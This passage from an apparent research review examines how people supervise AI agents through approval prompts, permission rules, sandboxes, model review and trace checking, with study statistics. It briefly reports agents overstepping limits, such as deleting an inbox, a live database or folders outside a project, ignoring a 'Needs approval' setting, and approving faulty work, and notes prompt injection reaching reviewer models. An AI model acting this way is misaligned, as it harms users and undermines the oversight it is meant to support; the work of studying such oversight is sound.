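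Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Some unsafe requests resembled the invoice example. Others, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, were recognizable as unsafe from the request alone.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Comprehension | Median time |
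|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional screen, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so the formulas given earlier yield a sensitivity (d′) of 1.26 and a criterion (c) of 0.75.

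People who saw the consequence screen were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones than people who saw the conventional screen (sensitivity was 0.52 higher), and they were also readier to refuse (the criterion was 0.57 lower). To catch as many unsafe requests through greater caution alone, people with the conventional screen would have had to refuse about 29% of safe requests, compared with the 14% that the consequence group refused.

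The change in caution is clearer than the change in judgement. If all the decisions were independent, the fall in criterion would be about four standard errors and the rise in sensitivity a little under two. Both changes are less certain than that would imply, because each person made 12 decisions. The rise in comprehension also suggests that judgement improved.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether organizing those facts around the consequence also helps. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the type of task, the consequence screen led to an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They describe the analysis as exploratory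 and did not preregister it. Decisions seemed to take about five seconds less with the consequence screen than with the full log.

The consequence screen didn't help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when information passes through several files on its way out.

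Unsafe requests would be much rarer in ordinary use than in the study. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, those using the consequence screen would catch about three more unsafe requests than those using the conventional screen, but would also wrongly refuse about 58 more safe ones. That is about 19 wrong refusals for each extra catch, compared with about 60 for the alarming warning in the earlier invented example. But people who hardly ever see an unsafe request would probably become quicker to approve everything.

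A consequence screen also needs software that can work out the consequence. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' monitoring software, which tracks which files an agent made from which others, flagged 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on the other six. When part of the agent's activity went unrecorded, the software found 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A user who trusts the statement may approve a violation that the software missed. The participants saw correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether people catch wrong ones.

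### What careful reading costs

Zhong and colleagues describe users facing hundreds of prompts in a session. At the consequence screen's median of 33 seconds per decision, 200 prompts would take about 110 minutes, and at the conventional screen's median they would still take 54 minutes. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that prompts defeat the point of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

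In computer security, the best-known defence of people who don't bother is Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who ignore security advice are often being rational, because the advice costs them more effort than it saves. He proposed that advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × L

where Δp is how much the advice reduces a person's chance of becoming a victim, and L is what a victim loses. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so even advice that prevented every attack would be worth only about one second a day.

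Herley applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. He also found that banks usually refunded stolen money, so victims mostly lost time. Herley thought security experts had given no value to users' time and had considered the worst possible harm instead of the usual harm.

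The same calculation is discouraging for approval prompts. Suppose someone spends 110 minutes a working day on 200 prompts and catches 76% of harmful requests, as people did with the consequence screen. If each harmful action would take ten hours to repair, reading the prompts saves time overall only if the agent requests a harmful action at least once every four working days or so. This leaves out the effects of wrong refusals, of which there would be about 28 a day. It also assumes that people would read every prompt as slowly as volunteers read unfamiliar scenarios, though they would probably recognize many routine requests within seconds.

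However, agents may cause greater losses than phishing did. In 40% of the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, some of the harm was permanent, such as lost personal files with no backup or a leaked password. A bank can't reverse this kind of harm by issuing a refund. If a harmful action would do as much damage as losing 1,000 hours, spending 110 minutes a day reading prompts is worthwhile even if such a request comes only once in 400 working days. This calculation shows that the value of reading every prompt depends heavily on what the agent can access. It doesn't show that reading them all is worthwhile, because serious losses are probably overrepresented in public reports and nobody knows how often an ordinary user's agent would cause one.

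Herley's argument also relies on people having a fair idea of the risk. He thought that users understood the dangers better than the experts did, because most had ignored the advice for years without harm. Users of agents have had less time to learn, and some of the harm is hard to see. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 10% of users noticed the damage only later and 8% never noticed it. Someone whose agent has leaked a password may still think that approving everything has been safe.

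Herley still thought much security advice was beneficial in itself, and he asked experts to prioritize it and offer users more benefit for their effort. For agents, that would mean far fewer prompts. If a program could pick out the five most consequential requests in 200, a user could read them in less than three minutes. Assuming the same ten-hour repair, this would save as much time as it took if one harmful request came up about every 160 working days and was among the five. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether the user can undo an action and how, and that products ask for extra confirmation when undoing it would be hard. A user could then consider carefully before deleting the only copy of a file and quickly approve deleting one that is backed up.

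### How often users approve

Users approve nearly every action they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts turned off.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe and a perfect supervisor might approve even more of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, they clearly object when they understand the question and have opinions about it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that users most want to exercise judgement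 over the overall strategy. Approving one plan can also replace dozens of prompts, although it can't protect the user from an action that the agent adds later.

Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

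The decline looks like habituation, but it may also have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which the next section discusses. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

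In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who used the conventional screen refused 45% of unsafe requests. Their sensitivity (how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones) was 1.26, and their criterion (how reluctant they were to refuse) was 0.75. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused safe commands, but if they did so 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their sensitivity was about 0.78 and their criterion about 1.49. The comparison is crude because the people and tasks were different, but it suggests that the two groups differed at least as much in their readiness to refuse as in their ability to recognize danger. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, while the testers were busy with something else, as people who use agents normally are.

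### Neglect or a better strategy

Experienced users approve even more freely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

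Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can supervise well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Developers' own reports partly support this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Many also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or gain more privileges (76.6%), and at unexpected requests (63.6%). But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may monitor one task closely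 and leave another alone.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users who see every prompt can correct the agent by refusing, but once the prompts are gone they have to interrupt it, so the interruption rate could rise even if they paid no more attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more steering, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The Decoder, an AI news site, read the same data more sceptically, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

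People mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A correction can prevent damage, such as an edit to the wrong folder. But a user who is good at spotting when an agent has misunderstood the task may not notice that it is reading a password file.

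Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of interventions whether supervision is getting better or worse. To find out, they would have to plant harmful actions in realistic tasks and compare how many of those actions users catch in time when they approve each step and when they watch the run.

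Until someone does this, the best guide is probably whether the user could undo a mistake. Developers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, so approving most edits automatically and checking the result is probably a better use of their time than reading 200 prompts. Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in a large sample from Anthropic's business customers and outside developers as irreversible. The 40% rate of permanent damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports is compatible with this, because those reports cover only cases people thought worth reporting. Together, the figures suggest that most prompts concern actions the user could reverse and that a few deserve real attention.

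The same habit is riskier for someone whose agent manages email or pays bills. The user may have no test to run afterward, and the agent may have already sent the message by the time the user interrupts. Anthropic warns that the shift it observed may be slower or take a different form where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval prompts supports its argument. It proposes asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Yue was watching her agent but couldn't intervene effectively, because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

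## Setting permission rules in advance

A user who doesn't want to approve every action can make some decisions before the agent starts, or leave them to software. The main ways to do this are standing rules, sandboxes, approval of a whole plan, and review by another model. All four reduce the number of approval prompts, but each requires the user to foresee something about the task.

### What the user has to foresee

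Someone who sets a standing rule such as "never delete email" has to predict which kinds of action will come up and whether one answer will suit them all. If OpenClaw had enforced that rule, it would have saved Yue's inbox but also blocked any deletions she approved after reading the agent's suggestions.

To set up a sandbox, the user must foresee which folders, websites and accounts the task needs, but not what the agent will do with them. The agent can then act within those limits without asking. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the user may set limits that are too tight for the task to proceed or too loose to protect much. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database that a live service depended on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that let the agent change live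 systems during development work.

A user who approves a plan has to foresee how the agent will fill in the details. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and then the finished code. "Archive old newsletters" may look fine in a plan even if the user and the agent would classify different emails as newsletters.

With model review, a second language model checks each action and either lets it run or passes it to the user. Users still need foresight, because the reviewer has access only to what they wrote. Someone who types "fix this bug" hasn't said whether the agent may delete the test data. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't fill such gaps, because only the user has the missing information. They also warn that a prompt injection that works on the agent may also work on the reviewer.

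### What products offer

As of April 2026, 16 of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 supported written rules. Ordinary users mostly write their rules as plain-language instructions to the model, which nothing enforces. Writing rules that the program itself enforces usually requires editing a configuration file or writing code, so people with the least technical skill tend to get the weakest protection.

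In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a model, which they could barely see or adjust. Codex offered model review openly and left it off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser.

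Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when drafts were set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but anyone who chose that setting had good reason to expect Claude to ask first.

Permissions could also be difficult to revoke. Once a user had let Claude Cowork delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to undo this inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. These products change quickly, so Anthropic and OpenAI may since have fixed some of the problems.

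Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 designs, mostly from research papers. Twelve aimed to spare users the work of writing rules, and five of those predicted the rules without asking the user for any. None of the 21 fully combined low effort with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on AI. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Even when users can revoke a permission, doing so can mislead them about what the agent can still access. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns a request such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a permission, which the user can check before adding it. If two permissions overlap, removing one may leave the access in place.

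In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They took this as evidence that companies had learned not to trust models with the job. That argument is now much weaker, because Michael and Roesner found model review in Claude and Codex weeks later. Anthropic has since made auto mode, its version of model review, the default in Claude Code.

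Auto mode may still miss limits that the user has only implied. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers through it. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had previously allowed, for instance by deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped six of these. The test was somewhat unfair because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while the researchers judged it by the definition of a limit used in their own competing system. But a user who expects auto mode to keep an agent inside one project could be badly mistaken.

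Phone agents that answer permission pop-ups themselves are inconsistent too. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found, in a test with five Android apps, that the agents' answers varied with the task and with which app seemed to be requesting permission.

### An experiment with users' own rules

Yan tested whether people are better protected when they write their own rules. In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

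The participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve everything (34 people):** they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review (44 people):** a model had decided in advance to let eight actions run and to pass ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Own rules (35 people):** before the day began, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories. These were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

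Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount of money or recipient.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including setting the rules |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went through in all three groups. People with rules saw about seven fewer prompts each than people asked to approve every action, but the rules didn't reliably save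 time.

Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs, despite the difference in protection.

The model-review result is weak evidence about the model's own judgement, because the model referred every overreach action to the user. Participants then approved 46% of those actions.

### Where the rules failed

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants explicitly approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

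The few rules that settled a decision did fairly well, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, or 67%. But people who choose "never" are probably warier to begin with, so forcing everyone to choose between "allow" and "never" might not work as well.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport, and two other categories also mixed necessary actions with overreach. The private-information category contained only overreach, but people could not have known that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" there too. Some people seemed reluctant to commit even when they had a firm view. Before the task, everyone judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, someone with their own rules had answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

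It is harder to explain why people with their own rules approved so much once a prompt appeared. The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
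| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference arises because anyone with a "never" rule for private information saw no prompts about private messages, which left the more willing people to answer them. This can't explain the whole gap, because even counting everything that the "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions ran in this group, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky actions, though Yan's data can't confirm this. The number of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since the model-review group saw about as many.

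### Objections to the experiment

Users may have wanted some of the overreach. Yan counted any action that went beyond the task as overreach, whether or not it would do harm, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. Leaving that call out raises the share of overreach blocked to 68% when users had to approve each action, 60% with model review and about 45% with users' own rules, so users' own rules still blocked the least. The agent's actions also matched participants' earlier answers about as often with their own rules as with model review, so the rules did no better by participants' own standards. Participants with their own rules saw 56 prompts to approve something they had earlier said the agent should never do, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but then their earlier answers were a poor basis for a rule.

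Assignment to the three designs was not fully random, because Yan found too few people in the rules group and extended recruitment for that group alone. The extension didn't create the result, which was already present in the 94 people recruited before it. Among them, those with their own rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). But only 16 of the 94 were in the rules group, when an even split would have put about 31 there. If more people quit the rules design, those who stayed may have differed from the people in the other groups.

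In this earlier sample, the rules group let through more overreach and also 3.8 points more of the necessary actions. Applying both differences to the rates of the group that approved everything gives a sensitivity of about 1.6 with rules and 1.8 without, and a criterion of about 1.2 and 0.7 respectively. This rough estimate suggests that people with rules were mainly less ready to refuse, and only slightly worse at telling overreach from necessary actions.

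The consequences were simulated, and the average session lasted about 11 minutes. People would probably refuse more if their own money and messages were at stake. There is no obvious reason this would help one design much more than another, but nobody has tested it. Over several months, users might improve their rules or get tired of the prompts that "ask" produces.

In the experiment, the rules also had an advantage they might lack in a real product, because Yan had checked by hand which category each action belonged to. Yan's working prototype instead uses a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

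### Narrower rules

Four broad categories are a crude way to express what someone wants, so the experiment doesn't show that all rules written in advance fail. Yan suggests that a program could detect when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer a rule for that recipient only. The user would then decide about a case they had already seen, which takes less foresight.

Li and colleagues built such a system, called ConLeash. When an agent wants to search a folder, the user can choose to always allow searches there. ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search somewhere else or delete a file. Ordinary "Always Allow" buttons, by contrast, often cover everything a tool can do.

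Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the ordinary permission buttons in a study of 16 people who had used AI agents. Thirteen said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, apparently because the narrower permissions felt safer to grant. ConLeash also let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them.

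Participants could also write absolute limits in plain language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is a US tax form). ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 limits into rules that the program enforced. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. A lay user might well write a limit like that, and would then have to find out that it hadn't worked.

The results are promising, but the participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the figures cover which permissions they chose but don't measure whether those choices were good. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each tool call, so a wrong description can lead it to skip a prompt the user should have seen.

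### Rules learned from past choices

Software could also spare users the work of writing rules by predicting what they would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked roughly 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share, such as a passport number for a flight booking, participants chose always, just this once, not this time or never. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier answers, their background and the answers of similar people.

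The model's predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time for the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. But a program that approved everything would have been right about 69% of the time, because about 69% of the answers in the data were "always share". With no record of a person's choices, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. Answers about one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%, so it did learn something about individuals. It still approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. With some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details, its mistakes were mostly of the safer kind, refusing what the person would have allowed.

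Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, but participants on average gave one of the two provisional answers more than half the time. The model is therefore untested on the decisions people prefer to make case by case, which is how most of Yan's participants wanted to decide.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user, so a model that predicted users' answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Participants often shared too much. When they wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time.

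Records from everyday use would probably be a worse guide to what users want. Wu and colleagues asked people about privacy beforehand and warned them with every question that the agent might request unnecessary data. People at work answer prompts in a hurry, and Salerno and colleagues found that time and fatigue affect how closely practitioners monitor their agents. Since Claude Code's users accept 97% of prompts, a program that always approved would agree with them 97% of the time without learning anything about what they want.

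Past choices are therefore reliable evidence of a user's preferences only if the user was paying attention. A product could give more weight to slow decisions and refusals, and ignore approvals given within a second during a long run of prompts, though nobody has shown that this would distinguish preference from fatigue. Showing users each inferred rule and letting them reject it would be safer. Two of the designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules from users' choices but give users no way to prevent or reverse the update, so one approval given out of fatigue could become a lasting permission.

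## Checking what the agent did

Prompts and rules don't prevent every mistake, so someone still has to check the agent's work. That person has to suspect a particular fault, produce evidence that would reveal it, read the evidence correctly and repair the damage. Suppose an agent has archived old newsletters. The user might suspect that it also archived bills from companies that send newsletters, search the archive for the electricity company's name, spot last month's bill and move it back. Glancing at the inbox to see if it looks tidy would not reveal the missing bill.

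### Where checks fail

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Looks Fine to Me* how far people got through these steps. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious fault for another and code with a hidden fault for the third. Participants had to run supplied tests before handing in the code. The tests caught the obvious faults but not the hidden ones. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

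The researchers had usable results for 71 cases with a hidden fault. The table shows how many cases reached each step.

| Step | Cases that got this far | Cases that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden fault | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied tests alone |
| Checked further | 65 | 23 made only general checks |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 5 looked into a different risk |
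| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Recognized the fault | 30 | 4 failed to repair it |
| Repaired the fault | 26 | |

Participants repaired two more faults in other ways, at least one by reading the code and editing it directly. That makes 28 repairs in 71 cases, or 39%.

Few people failed because they skipped checking. The largest group made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Many users already have a habit of checking. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. But a check helps only if it can expose the actual fault.

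One of the programming tasks shows how a sensible check can miss an error. Participants asked the agent for a function that totals each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them. This table uses invented amounts to show what three possible tests would reveal.

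| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Someone who tests the code with a cancelled charge has thought about the requirements but still learns nothing about refunds. Only the test with a refund produces a wrong total. The person then has to realize that the total should be zero, correct the code and run the test again. In five of the 71 cases, participants had evidence like this but didn't recognize what it meant.

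Some faults were much easier to find than others. Nine of the 12 people who received the faulty refund code repaired it. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but its code also wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people repaired that fault, which shows up only if someone tests a class that starts exactly when the previous one ends. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

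Handing the check to an agent doesn't remove the need to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and classified 44 of them as incorrect verification, where an agent approved faulty work. The original mistakes included invented facts, wrong decisions and misread observations. The checker would have had to look for a fact's source to catch that it was invented, and look again at the file or web page to catch a misread observation.

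### Confidence, skill and practice

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden fault remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement as 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after these failures as after repairs (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

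People without much expertise can be just as satisfied with flawed work. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience made charts with ChatGPT. They rated their confidence at an average of 3.73 out of 5, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. Some said they didn't trust ChatGPT with complicated charts, but participants rarely checked its output and tended to react only when something seemed wrong.

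Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. The 16 programmers who repaired one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Across all 71 cases, people spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they repaired the fault (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). But finding a fault could have raised both the ratings and the times, because repairs take time and someone who has just caught a mistake has good reason to feel thorough. These differences therefore don't prove that people who missed a fault would have found it by checking for longer.

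It would be hard to build a product that distinguishes good checking from poor checking by measuring activity. People who repaired the fault spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't repair it. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are very rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it makes sense that people who know more about code can think of more ways for it to fail. People who often gave agents long tasks were not detectably better at finding faults than people who seldom did. A study of 36 people could have missed a small benefit, but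 using agents regularly may teach people little about where the agents' work goes wrong. If an agent usually succeeds, its user has few failures to learn from and may not notice some of them.

Participants did much better in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They repaired 51% of the hidden faults (18 of 35), up from 28% (10 of 36), and the improvement remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks. About 91% of people checked beyond the supplied tests in both rounds, so the gain came from better checks. People also misread the evidence less often, in one of the 20 cases where they had produced it, down from four of 15 in the first round.

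Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants may also have realized what the experiment was about, since one said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People who use agents at home rarely receive a list of the mistakes they missed. Even after receiving such a list, participants were almost as confident in the second round as in the first.

The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what regular AI users told the researchers in earlier interviews. One said that an article invented by an AI "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. Another checked the system's work at first but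 stopped after it kept doing well. If an agent fails once in a hundred tasks, a user who becomes careful after each failure may have relaxed long before the next one.

The participants had nothing of their own at stake, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Programmers would probably check more carefully before releasing code that customers depend on, but they would also have far more code to check.

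### What a better trace changes

The evidence of a mistake is often in the agent's trace. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent did anything about it. People have trouble finding this evidence because traces contain so much else. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 recorded runs by web agents and judged that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest included scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts. Several research groups have therefore designed traces that are easier to check.

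*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and shows a log of its steps alongside screenshots.

In the first study, participants used this ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

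The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations also suggest a reason for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a summary of a sensible plan won't reveal that the agent copied the wrong price from the page.

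For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four and the new one for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
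| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either trace, and that the difference came from accepting two more right answers with the new one. The new trace therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. It also made their confidence less useful, because they were about equally sure whether they accepted a wrong answer or a right one. With the ordinary trace, they were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer.

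The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark. A user who trusted the mark had no reason to look further. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it shows that people can feel better informed without catching more mistakes.

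Peng and Li got a more encouraging result with AgentTrace, the prototype they designed after their interviews. It has five views:

- A timeline groups the agent's commands into readable steps, such as installing packages or changing settings.
- A map of resources shows which files, packages, websites and network ports the agent touched.
- A permission history shows which tool and account the agent used for each step, whether a skill was involved and whether the user had approved it.
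- A provenance view links each action to what prompted it, such as the user's request, a skill's setup instructions or a web page.
- A summary of persistent changes lists what remains after the task, such as altered files or scheduled jobs.

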